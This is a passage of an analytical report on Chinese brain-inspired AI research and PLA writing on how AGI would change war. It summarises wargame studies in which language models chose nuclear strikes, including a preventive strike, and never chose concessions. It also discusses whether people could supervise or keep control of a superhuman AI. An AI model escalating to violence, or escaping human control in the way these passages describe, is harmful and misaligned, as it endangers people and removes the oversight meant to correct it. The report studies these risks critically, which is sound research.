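Chinese engineers have built several such chips. Tsinghua University's Tianjic can run both ordinary and spiking networks, and Kania notes that its designers presented it as a step toward AGI. Software is further behind. In *类脑计算软硬件生态的现状与展望*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 influential papers on neuromorphic computing from the past decade and found that more than 42 percent were about hardware, while fewer than 5 percent were about the compilers and other tools used to program it. They attribute this to the lack of a common instruction set, the list of basic operations that a family of chips can carry out, without which each chip needs its own software.

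### Mapping the brain's circuits

Brain mapping, or connectomics, is meant to supply designs for these networks by showing how real neurons connect. At the finest scale, researchers slice brain tissue, stain it with heavy metals and photograph it under an electron microscope. Software aligns the images, and AI traces each cell from one slice to the next. Coarser maps show connections between groups of neurons, or between whole regions in a living brain. In *脑空间信息学*, Luo Qingming (2017) argued that such maps could connect brain science with brain-inspired AI, because researchers could extract connection patterns from them.

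The human brain is still far too large for a complete map of this kind. Hannas and colleagues put it at about 86 billion neurons, each with up to 50,000 connections. Researchers first mapped a roundworm, which has 302 neurons, and a 2020 map of a fly covered about 25,000. Even a full map would leave much unexplained, because a network's wiring limits what it can compute but doesn't determine what it does.

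Much of this research falls under the China Brain Project, a national programme for 2016 to 2030. The government approved it in March 2016. The science ministry formally launched it in 2021, according to *跨学科开启头脑风暴 促进脑科学交叉与融合* by Pu Muming, the Shanghai neuroscientist who led the project's design. The call for proposals, *脑科学与类脑研究重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021), budgeted 3.148 billion yuan of state money for 59 research topics in five areas. One area covers brain-inspired computing and brain-machine technology. The others are the basis of cognition, brain disease, the development of children's brains, and technical platforms.

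### Brain-computer interfaces and hybrid intelligence

A brain-computer interface links an existing brain to a computer. Electrodes pick up the brain's electrical activity, and AI software looks for patterns that match an intention, such as moving an arm. The computer then sends the command to a robotic arm or a cursor. As Huanqiu explains, some systems can also send signals back into the brain, aimed so far mainly at medical treatment. Placing electrodes closer to the neurons improves the signal but increases the risks. Invasive devices touch brain tissue, semi-invasive ones sit inside the skull but outside the brain, and non-invasive ones read from the scalp, where the signal is slow and ambiguous.

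The military hope for this technology is hybrid intelligence, which Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi forecast would be the highest form of future intelligence. Jamestown Foundation's *A Smarter Battlefield* quotes a Xinhua article that lists "brain-machine fusion" among the core concepts of intelligentized operations. A hybrid system avoids the hardest problem in general AI because the person in it already has general intelligence. The machine adds speed and memory, and the interface only has to carry enough information between the person and the machine.

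Brain-computer interfaces can't yet transmit much information. The Chinese semi-invasive system Beinao-1 has 128 channels, a long way from what sharing a commander's view of a battle would require. Ji Chunhong's *脑机接口，让微电极“转写”意念代码* (2025) reports that the system's first patient, paralysed in a car accident, learned to drink and eat with its help and left a Beijing hospital on 1 December 2025. Huanqiu's *2025年我国脑机接口产业发展成效显著* puts the number of Chinese clinical cases with invasive devices in the dozens, while several non-invasive devices are already in mass production. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *Key BCI Technologies Accelerate on the Fast Track* (2025) reports that seven ministries want breakthroughs in the core technologies by 2027.

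### What military authors want from brain science

Tong Li, an associate professor at the PLA Information Engineering University, set out four military uses in an October 2016 *PLA Daily* article, *“脑计划”开启“智能战士”还远吗？*. The Chinese names for these uses are short and easy to confuse.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 仿脑, "imitating the brain" | Machines that recognise, reason and judge as people do | Intelligent weapons and robots |
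| 脑控, "control by the brain" | People steer machines by thought | Drones flown through a scalp interface |
| 超脑, "surpassing the brain" | Stimulation that improves a soldier's mind | Mild electric current to keep troops alert |
| 控脑, "controlling the brain" | Interference with another person's thinking | Disrupting an enemy's nervous activity |

Only the first of these is a route to general AI, and Tong overstated its progress by writing that the United States, Russia and Japan already fielded highly intelligent robots of this kind, when no military robot in 2016 had anything like human judgement. The article's evidence for thought control was more modest and more believable. Researchers at Tong's university had steered drones and robots with signals from the scalp, and a thought-controlled drone had flown nine metres at an American contest that year.

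In 2017 General He Fuchu also wrote that operations would spread to the "domain of consciousness" and that "the human brain will become a new combat space". He predicted weapons that interfere with people's consciousness. PLA authors call superiority in this contest 制脑权 ("mental dominance"). The idea draws on psychological warfare as much as on neuroscience, and it doesn't require an intelligent machine.

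Wu Haitao, a researcher in the Academy of Military Sciences' medical institute, wrote in *PLA Daily* in 2019 about "brain networking", which would directly connect the brains of commanders and soldiers. Wu admitted the technology was "far from mature" but thought networks of linked brains would inevitably surpass "weak artificial intelligence". They might coordinate perception, logistics, weapons and command well enough to seize brief opportunities. Writers at the National University of Defense Technology had described a similar "combat brain" in 2017, meant to improve a commander's grasp of the situation.

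The experimental support for this is thin. Kania mentions a Zhejiang University study in which a person's brain signals guided a rat with implanted electrodes through a maze. Steering a rat takes a few simple directions, but a platoon leader would need to send messages like "the bridge is mined, go round by the ford", and nobody knows how to read such a thought from one brain and write it into another.

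Hu Dewen, who has led brain-computer interface research at the National University of Defense Technology, stays closer to technology that already works. Hu wants to combine the high functionality of machines with human intelligence in a single equipment system, and urges the PLA to treat artificial, biological and hybrid intelligence as related fields. Hu's team has worked on interfaces for more than 20 years and has used brain signals recorded from the scalp to operate a robot, a vehicle and a computer.

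Kania judges these ideas relatively authoritative because senior military scientists have repeated them for nearly a decade, but unlikely to be official doctrine.

### Does likeness to the brain make a machine general?

The argument for a brain-inspired route to general AI assumes that the human brain is generally intelligent and that a machine that works like the brain will be too. The second assumption is doubtful. Fly brains also use spikes and very little power, but flies are not generally intelligent, so human intelligence must be general because of something that fly brains lack. A machine that copies only the spikes and low power use could be a very efficient narrow AI.

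Chinese neuroscientists concede that they don't know which features of the brain AI should copy. In *脑科学研究的三大发展方向* (2019), Pu Muming said that scientists understood well how single nerve cells process information but knew very little about the brain's network as a whole, and had only a rough grasp of thought, choice and consciousness. A general AI would need these abilities. A more recent forum of Chinese experts, reported in *Toward the Co-evolution of Artificial Intelligence and Brain Science*, agreed that barriers between brain science, algorithm design and computer engineering make it hard to turn neural mechanisms into working algorithms.

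One Chinese reply is that a complete copy of the brain is unnecessary. Zhang Xu, a neuroscientist who heads a brain-inspired research institute in Guangdong, told Huanqiu that the field borrows the brain's structure and working principles and does not simply imitate it. CBICR's *Research and development of the first heterogeneous fusion neuromorphic computer* supports this reply, describing how the Tsinghua team behind Tianjic spent nearly ten years building chips, systems and software without a full understanding of the brain. The reply is reasonable as engineering, but it somewhat weakens the argument for following the brain. If designers borrow only some of its principles, the brain's example no longer guarantees the result, and they have to test whether each principle improves on ordinary AI.

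Shi Luping, who leads the Tsinghua group, gives a more philosophical reply. Human intelligence runs on carbon and computers run on silicon, and Shi believes that because the two elements are so similar in structure, silicon must be able to do whatever carbon can. Even if that is true, it shows only that general AI is possible. It gives no reason to prefer spiking chips to other designs, since ordinary neural networks also run on silicon.

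Huang Tiejun's Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence aimed in 2020 to build a system that was "brain-like in function" and outperformed the brain. This suggests a better version of the argument, in which the brain is a source of ideas and a standard to beat. The neural network came from neuroscience, and another important idea could plausibly come from there too. That is a good reason to fund the research, but not to expect it to produce general AI before other approaches do.

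### SpikingBrain

The SpikingBrain models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation are a useful test because they apply brain-inspired ideas to large language models. Pan, Feng and colleagues released the first two in September 2025, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) followed in April with a 5-billion-parameter model and a version that also handles images.

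The team built each model by replacing some parts of an existing model from Alibaba's Qwen family and training the result further, rather than starting from a brain-like design.

| | SpikingBrain-7B | SpikingBrain2.0-5B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
| Continued pre-training | About 150 billion tokens | 14 billion tokens |
| Speed-up before the first word of a reply, with 4 million tokens of input | More than 100 times | About 10 times |
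| Empty places in the spike sequences | 69.15% | 64.31% |

(A token is a word or piece of a word. The two speed-ups have different baselines, so they don't show that the newer model is slower.)

Most of the speed comes from a change in how the models handle earlier text. A standard Transformer, the design behind most language models, compares each new token with every token before it, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. SpikingBrain-7B instead combines a short window of recent text with "linear attention", which folds earlier text into a running summary of fixed size. In an interview by Chen Zishuai, *首款类脑脉冲大模型“瞬悉1.0”团队科学家接受《环球时报》专访*, Li Guoqi, one of the lead scientists, compares the summary to human memory, which keeps the main points and drops the exact words. The comparison is fair, but engineers elsewhere use linear attention without mentioning the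 brain. Linear attention also loses details, so the 2026 model adds layers that keep the full record of earlier text and use selected parts of it.

Leaky neurons like the one in the worked example are hard to train at this scale, so the team removed the leak and made the threshold adjust to the size of the signal. The neuron then turns a number into a count of spikes in one step. With a threshold of 0.5, a signal of 1.6 becomes three spikes, and a suitable chip can add a weight three times instead of multiplying. Unlike the leaky neuron, this one does not respond to the timing of its inputs. It works much like rounding numbers to save power, and the 2026 paper itself discusses it as a form of quantization (the engineering term for such rounding).

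The results are good as efficiency research. SpikingBrain2.0 keeps more than 95 percent of Qwen3-4B's average score on general benchmarks, and spike coding lowers its performance by only 0.69 percent. Converting both the text and the image versions took fewer than 7,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's A100 chips. In simulation, spike coding reduced chip area by 70.6 percent and power use by a little under half, compared with ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. The team trained the 2025 models on hundreds of processors from the Chinese company MetaX, which matters because China has trouble buying Nvidia's best chips.

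The models provide little evidence on whether brain-like design leads to general AI, because their abilities come from Qwen. Pan, Feng and colleagues report using about 2 percent of the data needed to train a comparable model from scratch, but that figure covers only the conversion of a model that had already learned from trillions of tokens. It does not show that the models can learn from few examples, as the brain does. A real test would train a brain-inspired model and an ordinary one of the same size from scratch on the same small dataset, then compare how well they handle new tasks.

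Efficiency alone might make a model useful to a military. A model that reads very long reports on modest hardware would be useful in a command vehicle, even if it could do nothing else.

### How much of the work is military

The clearest recent link is in neuromorphic computing. Staff of the Academy of Military Sciences and the National University of Defense Technology co-wrote the 2026 survey of 500 papers, and a defence key laboratory programme helped to fund it. The applications it covers are computer vision on small devices, robot navigation, scientific computing and biological signals. The first two could be used in military drones or in civilian warehouses.

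Military hospitals and medical institutes also take part. *感觉编码时空活动模式的类脑表达与计算* (Wang Weidong, 2025), from the PLA General Hospital, proposes a building block, based on the path from the retina to the visual cortex, for a large brain-inspired model. It discusses sensory coding and how such a model could learn. Wang's background is in biomedical engineering. In *美国“脑计划”实施特点分析及启示*, Zu, Wang and colleagues (2023), most of them from the Academy of Military Sciences' medical institute, describe the world's major countries as racing for strategic priority in brain technology and study the American programme for lessons.

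Some civilian laboratories have military partners or funding. Kania reports that the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission funded human-machine interaction research at Tsinghua, and that the Academy of Military Sciences was among the institutions with joint laboratories or partnerships in hybrid intelligence at Tianjin University. The Tianjin interface team's account in Huanqiu mostly describes medical work, including a robotic arm for disabled people and a way to measure pressure inside the skull without surgery, although the team also sent an interface into orbit in 2016. A 2018 Tianjin city plan called for research on brain-controlled unmanned systems and automatic sniper rifles.

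Kania also believes that the commission runs a military brain project alongside the civilian one. The government has never announced it, and Kania infers its existence from scattered references, such as one to a military medical professor who works on both. These references are decent evidence that the project exists, but its size and results remain unknown.

Pan, Feng and colleagues developed SpikingBrain to process long texts efficiently and to train large models without Nvidia's chips, and they state no military aim. Most of them work at civilian institutions, but one also lists Beihang University, which does a lot of defence research, and the Institute of Automation built the wargame program Prophet. These connections do not show that anyone has planned a military use for SpikingBrain, though they make one easy to imagine.

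*Warfare at the speed of thought* (2025), a blog article from the International Committee of the Red Cross, says China integrates civilian research, military applications and state-backed development of brain-computer interfaces "under a unified national strategy". The joint laboratories and shared funding support part of that description. The claim that the strategy is unified is harder to support, because the known clinical work is medical, the civilian brain project spreads its money over 59 topics, and the military project remains undisclosed.

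## The argument that general AI would transform war

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University, considers how general AI would affect war rather than how to build it. It goes further than most PLA writing on AI. The article filled a page of *PLA Daily* on 21 January 2025, in a Military Forum column on intelligentized warfare that had run for more than 70 instalments by April 2023. Hu, a wargame designer, is the better known of the two. By 2020 Hu's audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform, and Xi Jinping signed the order awarding Hu a military merit citation.

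Rong and Hu organise the article around questions, such as whether AGI will make war disappear, and they answer only some of them. Their reasoning comes down to six claims:

1. AGI is more than an enabling technology, because it is faster and knows more than people, and because it speeds up science itself.
2. It makes miscalculation rarer, but it is opaque and can make leaders overconfident.
3. It favours the attacker, so striking first becomes the best defence.
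4. It deters fully only if it may fire without human permission.
5. It may become too capable for people to supervise.
6. The form of war will change, but its essence, which lies in "human nature", will not.

### More than an enabling technology

Rong and Hu argue that AGI would do more than make existing weapons smarter and more efficient, which they say is all that many people expect of large models. On the view they reject, AI will prove similar to cyberwarfare, for which many countries once had high hopes that now look somewhat exaggerated. Rong and Hu reply that AGI is different because it reacts faster than people, knows more, improves in short cycles and would give autonomous weapons advanced intelligence. "More importantly", they add, it would accelerate scientific and technological progress.

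Most of these reasons would also apply to an enabling technology. A missile-defence computer already reacts faster than any officer, though it isn't considered AGI. A smarter drone swarm is a better weapon, and enabling technologies are expected to make weapons better.

The point about science is much stronger. Better radar improves a few kinds of weapon, but a machine that does research could improve radar, batteries, explosives and AI itself. Suppose AGI let one country do research at four times the normal speed. After a year it would be three years ahead of an equally matched rival without AGI, and after two years, six years ahead. If the machine also improved itself, the gap would grow faster. Huanqiu has relayed a version of this argument from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Schmidt says steel, steam and nuclear fission were each a single technology, whereas he expects a country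 with AGI to use it to build better AGI and so take the lead in every scientific field.

A scientific lead takes time to become a military one, because a country still has to test new weapons, build factories for them and train troops to use them. Meanwhile, a rival may copy or steal the designs. Schmidt's own example is the American nuclear advantage of the 1940s, which lasted only briefly before the Soviet Union caught up.

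Some American scholars have argued for the position that Rong and Hu reject. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, treats AGI as an addition to the existing security landscape that will probably follow the path of earlier "non-kinetic" technologies (those that do not work by physical force). Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to give military advantages to the country that develops it, but declines to judge how soon it might arrive. Comparing AGI with cyber weapons is reasonable if AGI turns out to be one more tool, but much less so if it can invent new tools. Neither side can settle which it will be by looking at cyberwarfare.

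Rong and Hu's claim is harder to assess because they count large language models as AGI. This lets them use the behaviour of current chatbots as evidence about a future human-level machine, as they do when discussing nuclear weapons.

### Fewer mistakes and more fog

Geoffrey Blainey, a historian whom Rong and Hu cite, argued that wars begin when leaders misjudge each other's strength or will. If AGI makes such mistakes rarer, war might become rarer too, and some scholars have speculated that it could disappear. Rong and Hu accept that AGI would prevent much miscalculation but not that it would end war, since some wars have other causes. They also argue that AGI would create its own "artificial intelligence fog", a play on "the fog of war", because it is unpredictable and opaque and people have no experience of using it. Very precise predictions might even tempt leaders into desperate gambles.

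They are probably right, and a standard bargaining model gives a further reason. Two countries dispute something worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. Country A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, so it won't settle for less than 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Country B puts its own chance at 0.6 and won't settle for less than 0.5. The two demands add up to 1.1, so no division can satisfy both. In general a peaceful division exists only if

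p(A) + p(B) ≤ 1 + c(A) + c(B)

where p is each side's estimate of its own chance of winning and c is its cost of fighting. If an AGI shows A that its real chance is 0.5, A's demand falls to 0.4 and a settlement becomes possible. But suppose the AGI correctly reports 0.8. A now demands 0.7, while B has no reason to trust its rival's secret machine and still wants 0.5. The total rises to 1.2, so the dispute is harder to settle even though A's estimate has become more accurate. What keeps the peace is agreement about the likely outcome, and a machine that only one side trusts may reduce it.

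A narrower version of the hopeful view is easier to defend. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) thinks AI in early-warning systems could help prevent nuclear escalation, provided governments understand the risks better. Both sides in a crisis benefit if neither mistakes a false alarm for an attack.

### Why striking first might pay

Rong and Hu expect AGI to make weapons "strong in offense and difficult to defend against" because of speed and swarms. A country that waits may then lose its forces before it can use them, so its best defence is to attack first. Its rival can reason the same way, which creates a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe.

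The argument doesn't depend on AGI. A May 2020 article in PLA Daily made much the same argument about ordinary military AI, saying that machines shorten decisions, which gives the opponent less time to react and increases the temptation to strike first. The article also compared the arms race to a prisoner's dilemma, because no major power will risk falling behind even when the technology is unreliable.

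It is also unclear whether AGI would favour attack. The speed that helps a drone swarm would also help the interceptors that shoot it down, and a machine that finds flaws in an enemy's software can also find them in its owner's software so they can be fixed. Rong and Hu assert that AGI gives the attacker an advantage without comparing how much it would help attack and defence.

Even a large offensive advantage might not make a first strike attractive between nuclear powers. Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that during the Cold War, a superpower that fired first could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike. To avoid such retaliation, an attacker has to destroy nearly all of the defender's nuclear weapons at once. If the defender has 200 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 percent of them, ten are left, enough to ruin ten cities.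 AGI would have to find submarines and mobile launchers with near-perfect reliability, and the attacker would have to trust that it had.

Chinese civilian scholars disagreed about AI's effect on nuclear stability well before 2025. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, described AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules, and concluded that it strengthens the great powers' conventional deterrence and leaves nuclear stability intact. Huang Zhong (2020), in *智能武器：国际权力斗争的新动力*, argued that countries with a lead in AI would be more willing to use or threaten strategic nuclear weapons, and that countries about to lose an "intelligent" war might turn to tactical ones. Nuclear use by a losing country is more plausible than a disarming first strike, because it requires only a conventional defeat and a leader who won't accept it. Jia and Wang's conclusion applies to the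 neural networks of 2020, and a machine that does its own research would not fit their description of AI as a rule-following tool.

Rong and Hu also worry about proliferation. They write that AGI is easier to use and spread than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, so countries that lag behind may put immature versions on the battlefield. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, similarly expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence because it spreads easily and is hard to trace. Rong and Hu's evidence is the rush of small and medium-sized countries to buy drones after recent wars. That shows how fast cheap weapons spread, but the most capable AI might be expensive to build, though cheap to copy once stolen. Fast proliferation would also shorten the lead that makes a first strike tempting.

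### Deterrence and the authority to fire

Rong and Hu describe an "ultimate" deterrent as one so powerful that nobody can use it, and their model is mutual nuclear destruction. They argue that AGI has some of the qualities of such a deterrent. It is fast, feels no empathy and carries out decisions without hesitation, and an opponent may overestimate it because nobody has experience of it.

Rong and Hu do not take a position on whether people or AGI should have the authority to fire. They think the deterrent effect would shrink greatly if people kept that authority, but giving it to AGI would leave human life and death to machines that have no stake in either.

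Nuclear deterrence is a counterexample to the first half of the dilemma. It has worked for decades with people holding the authority to fire, because an attacker can't be sure that those people will hold back. Human control weakens deterrence only if the fighting is so fast that a force waiting for permission to fire is destroyed before it gets it. *Humanity's Last Order*, a 2026 essay on AGI and war in *Small Wars Journal*, takes that view to the extreme, arguing that any military that keeps people "in the loop" (approving each attack) or even "on the loop" (watching, with the power to intervene) will lose.

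Automation could also make a threat more believable. Once missiles have landed, a leader may see no point in killing millions of people in return, and an enemy who expects this may not fear retaliation. A machine that retaliates automatically removes that doubt. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggests that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. But such a machine also removes the chance to recognise a false alarm. If it had a 1 percent chance each year of firing by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 30 years would be about 26 percent.

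*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) lists China among the seven of nine nuclear-armed states that have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear use. The dilemma between speed and human control is more pressing for conventional weapons such as drone swarms, where speed matters more and a mistake would do less harm.

Another weakness of AGI as a deterrent is that a government can't easily show its enemies what the software would do in a war without helping them prepare for it. With a missile, it can hold a public test and let them measure the damage. Rong and Hu only touch on this problem when they call AGI hard to assess.

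### The experiment on language models

Rong and Hu illustrate the danger of giving AI authority by citing wargaming research "at Cornell University" in which large models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" even from a neutral posture. The research is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), whose six researchers worked at Georgia Tech, Stanford, Northeastern University and the Hoover Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative, not at Cornell. Stanford HAI published a policy brief on the results, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). The mistake probably came from the press. Cornell hosted the preprint server where the paper first appeared, and journalists such as Cutler (2024), in *AI robots choose NUCLEAR strikes in simulated wargames*, credited the university with the study.

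Rivera and colleagues built a world of eight fictional nations, each named after a colour and loosely modelled on a real country. One language model controlled all eight. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, and a turn stood for a day:

1. The model received each nation's history, goals and current situation, with a list of 27 possible actions that ran from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes.
2. It wrote a short private analysis, then chose up to three actions, plus any number of messages to other nations.
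3. A separate language model summarised the consequences, which became part of the next day's instructions.

The team ran ten simulations for each of five models in each of three scenarios. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack, and the "neutral" one with no incident. "Neutral" describes the starting situation, though Rong and Hu take it to describe the models' posture. Some of the nations in that scenario still wanted to overturn the world order.

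Rivera and colleagues scored each action by severity with the formula 2^x − 4, where x runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for a nuclear strike. De-escalation scores −2, posturing 4, violent non-nuclear action 28 and a nuclear strike 60.

| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear strikes | Average escalation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
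| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0.00% | 4.79 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.10 |

All five models escalated at the start, and in some runs escalation rose by more than half in a single turn, so "suddenly" is fair. But GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used a nuclear weapon in any scenario, and in the two other models with safety training, nuclear strikes made up about one action in 500. GPT-4-Base, which used nuclear weapons heavily, lacks the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and avoid harm. Rivera and colleagues note that it doesn't represent the models that companies release.

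In one of its rare strikes, GPT-3.5, playing the nation Red, launched a full nuclear attack on Purple, which had just acquired nuclear weapons, "to neutralize their nuclear threat". This closely matches Rong and Hu's worry. The model's training texts presumably included such reasoning, since writers on strategy have discussed preventive attack for decades. Rivera and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and warn that the wording of the instructions probably affected the results.

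### Newer crisis games

The models that Rivera and colleagues tested were already old when Rong and Hu wrote. Payne ran a similar experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which played rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. In each turn, both players stated an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

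These models used nuclear weapons much more often. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, report that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's games. Full strategic war was rare. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's move with a harsher one to simulate accidents. Eight of the options were concessions of some kind, but no model ever chose one. When a model was losing, the most it did to de-escalate was fight less hard.

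Payne's results also bear on deterrence and miscalculation. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than they made the other side back down. After one side used nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit and lost all of them, but in games with a deadline it escalated sharply and won three-quarters. The models predicted each other fairly well except at the most critical moments. On the last turn of one game with a deadline, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive from GPT-5.2, which instead launched a nuclear campaign. This supports Rong and Hu's suspicion that better intelligence doesn't guarantee better judgement.

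Jensen and colleagues used a different method and found much more caution. They gave eight models 151 short scenarios with real countries as the decision-makers and collected about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, every model recommended using a nuclear weapon less than 2 percent of the time, while threats of nuclear force were more common, at roughly 8 to 22 percent. The Chinese models differed, with GLM and DeepSeek choosing nuclear options most often and Baidu's ERNIE least often.

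The two studies probably reached different results because they gave models different tasks. Jensen and colleagues asked for advice on a single decision, while Payne's models played a long contest that one side had to lose, with many small steps between peace and catastrophe. A model that avoids recommending nuclear weapons may therefore still use them in a war it has to fight turn by turn.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 percent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who consulted such a model once would not know that it might answer differently if asked again. These results are better evidence for Rong and Hu's "artificial intelligence fog" than the experiment they cite.

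Panda and Reddie object that these games produce data about language models, not about how people fight. They suggest that the models escalate because they learn from public texts, which give a distorted picture of nuclear strategy. The published literature is full of threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly finds that abstract scenarios like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation.

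The objection is sound for anyone who wants to predict human behaviour, but Rong and Hu were asking whether to give a machine the authority to fire, and that question calls for data about machines. Their use of the experiment is weak where it extends the results from language models to AGI. The way a commercial chatbot plays an invented country gives a military reason not to put that chatbot in charge, but a much more capable system might be more careful or more dangerous, and these games cannot show which.

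### Machines beyond supervision

Rong and Hu next ask whether people could supervise an AGI that surpassed them. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who has never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one, and research teams that doubt anyone could supervise superintelligent AI. They call the question "worthy of deep reflection" but do not discuss it further.

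Hinton's remark is a generalisation from a few cases, mostly people and animals. In human institutions, less able people sometimes direct more able ones, as when a minister directs a nuclear physicist. Such arrangements depend on law, shared loyalties and the physicist's dependence on the state. An AGI might have none of these ties, so the example gives only limited reassurance that people could direct one.

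Supervision can also fail long before a machine is smarter than people. An officer who watches a thousand drones can't check a thousand decisions a second, however simple each one is. Rong and Hu's worry about speed is therefore the more immediate one, and it applies to narrow AI too.

Later in the article they write that AI "must remain subject to human control" and that people must align it with human values. Oddly, they argue that people must keep control of AI because people may misuse it in moments of passion. That is a good argument for rules about who may use AI, but it doesn't address what to do if people can't control the AI itself.

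### What stays the same in war

According to the editor's note above the article, war is always violent and its purpose is always to coerce. Rong and Hu treat these two features differently.

Rong and Hu leave open whether machines fighting machines would still be "violent and bloody warfare", and whether a simulation could decide a war before it started. They also draw on the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argues that AI can change history through language, and that computers don't need killer robots when they can persuade people to pull the trigger. An AGI that won people's trust could manipulate what they believed about a conflict and weaken their will to fight. Rong and Hu ask whether "force" would then still belong in the definition of war.

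By contrast, they expect war to remain coercive, compelling an enemy to submit whether or not it is bloody. They believe the essence of war lies in "human nature", which for them covers culture, history, behaviour and values. They think AI can hardly replicate this.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the American research institute CSIS, similarly forecasts that technology will change the character of strategy but not its nature as a clash of human wills. The distinction goes back to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who defined war as an act of force to compel our enemy to do our will.

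However, this is a weak limit on the claim that AGI is revolutionary. If war means compelling an enemy, no weapon can change its essence, because anything that doesn't compel an enemy isn't war. Nuclear weapons left the essence of war unchanged in this sense, yet they changed what every major power dared to do. A definition that leaves out force also makes it hard to tell war from a trade embargo or a propaganda campaign.

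Rong and Hu appeal to human nature to argue that the essence of war will survive AGI. This argument also assumes that people will keep control of AGI, which they had just said they weren't sure of. War stays human as long as people decide what it is for. If an AGI escaped their control and pursued its own aims, the fighting might serve no human purpose.

They are equally conservative about theory. An AGI could reread the classics of strategy alongside economics and philosophy, and might produce original ideas. But they argue that the science of war is also practical, and that the practical side is beyond AGI. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. Most science is practical too, and they expect AGI to accelerate it. An AGI that directed weapons in a real war would also gain practical experience faster than any general.

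### Preparing for an AGI surprise attack

Rong and Hu end the article with modest advice. They write that the PLA should "boldly embrace" AGI while staying cautious, study it and strengthen oversight. Its first priorities should be working out how to cooperate with AGI and how to guard against an adversary's surprise strike with it. Their word for this strike, 突袭, means a sudden military attack rather than an unexpected technical breakthrough by a rival.

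This priority is defensive and follows from their belief that AGI favours whoever attacks first. They don't call for a crash programme to build AGI, set a date for it or propose striking first. But they don't explain how to guard against a first strike, and the obvious methods have drawbacks. Spreading forces out and hiding them is fairly safe. Letting machines return fire without waiting for orders would be faster, but would again raise the problem of who may fire. Foreign military planners might also see either step as preparation for an attack.

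In an afterword, Ye Chaoyang is more patient about timing. Ye cites Amara's law, the futurist Roy Amara's remark that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. Ye writes that each time people think they are 90 percent of the way to more general AI, they find they have barely passed 10 percent. But Ye thinks that nobody can stop technological progress, that it may change war in ways that go beyond current understanding, and that whoever sees the trend most clearly will be better placed to win.

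Amara's law is hard to act on because it has no definite endpoint for the short term. An officer could cite it in 2025 either to postpone spending on AGI or to start at once. Ye also writes of the "enabling applications" of AGI, the description that Rong and Hu had rejected in their opening paragraphs.

### The kind of break they foresee

Rong and Hu conclude that AGI will disrupt the concept of war far more than mechanization or informatization did. They expect machines to do much of the fighting, at a speed people can't match, and the advantage to lie with whoever attacks first. They also expect war to become easier to start, but they don't expect its purpose to change fundamentally. These changes depend on AGI arriving, and Rong and Hu don't predict when it will.

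Rong and Hu think the old theory will mostly survive, which is a smaller break than some American military writers foresee. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) expects an AI that exceeds human cognition within about a decade, followed by an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought.

They leave open how AGI would affect the distribution of power. They suggest that a weaker side might have no chance to act, and they ask whether small nations will still have a chance. They don't claim that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others, or say how long such dominance would last. They give one sentence to their best argument for that outcome, which is that AGI would speed up science.

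## The argument that AI changes war only by degree

Not all Chinese strategists expect the upheaval that Rong and Hu describe. Some think AI will give armies better weapons and faster decisions without opening a new age of war. Others accept a new age but think the essence of war will stay the same. They distinguish, as Rong and Hu do, between this essence and the form of war (战争形态), meaning the weapons, organisation and methods typical of a period.

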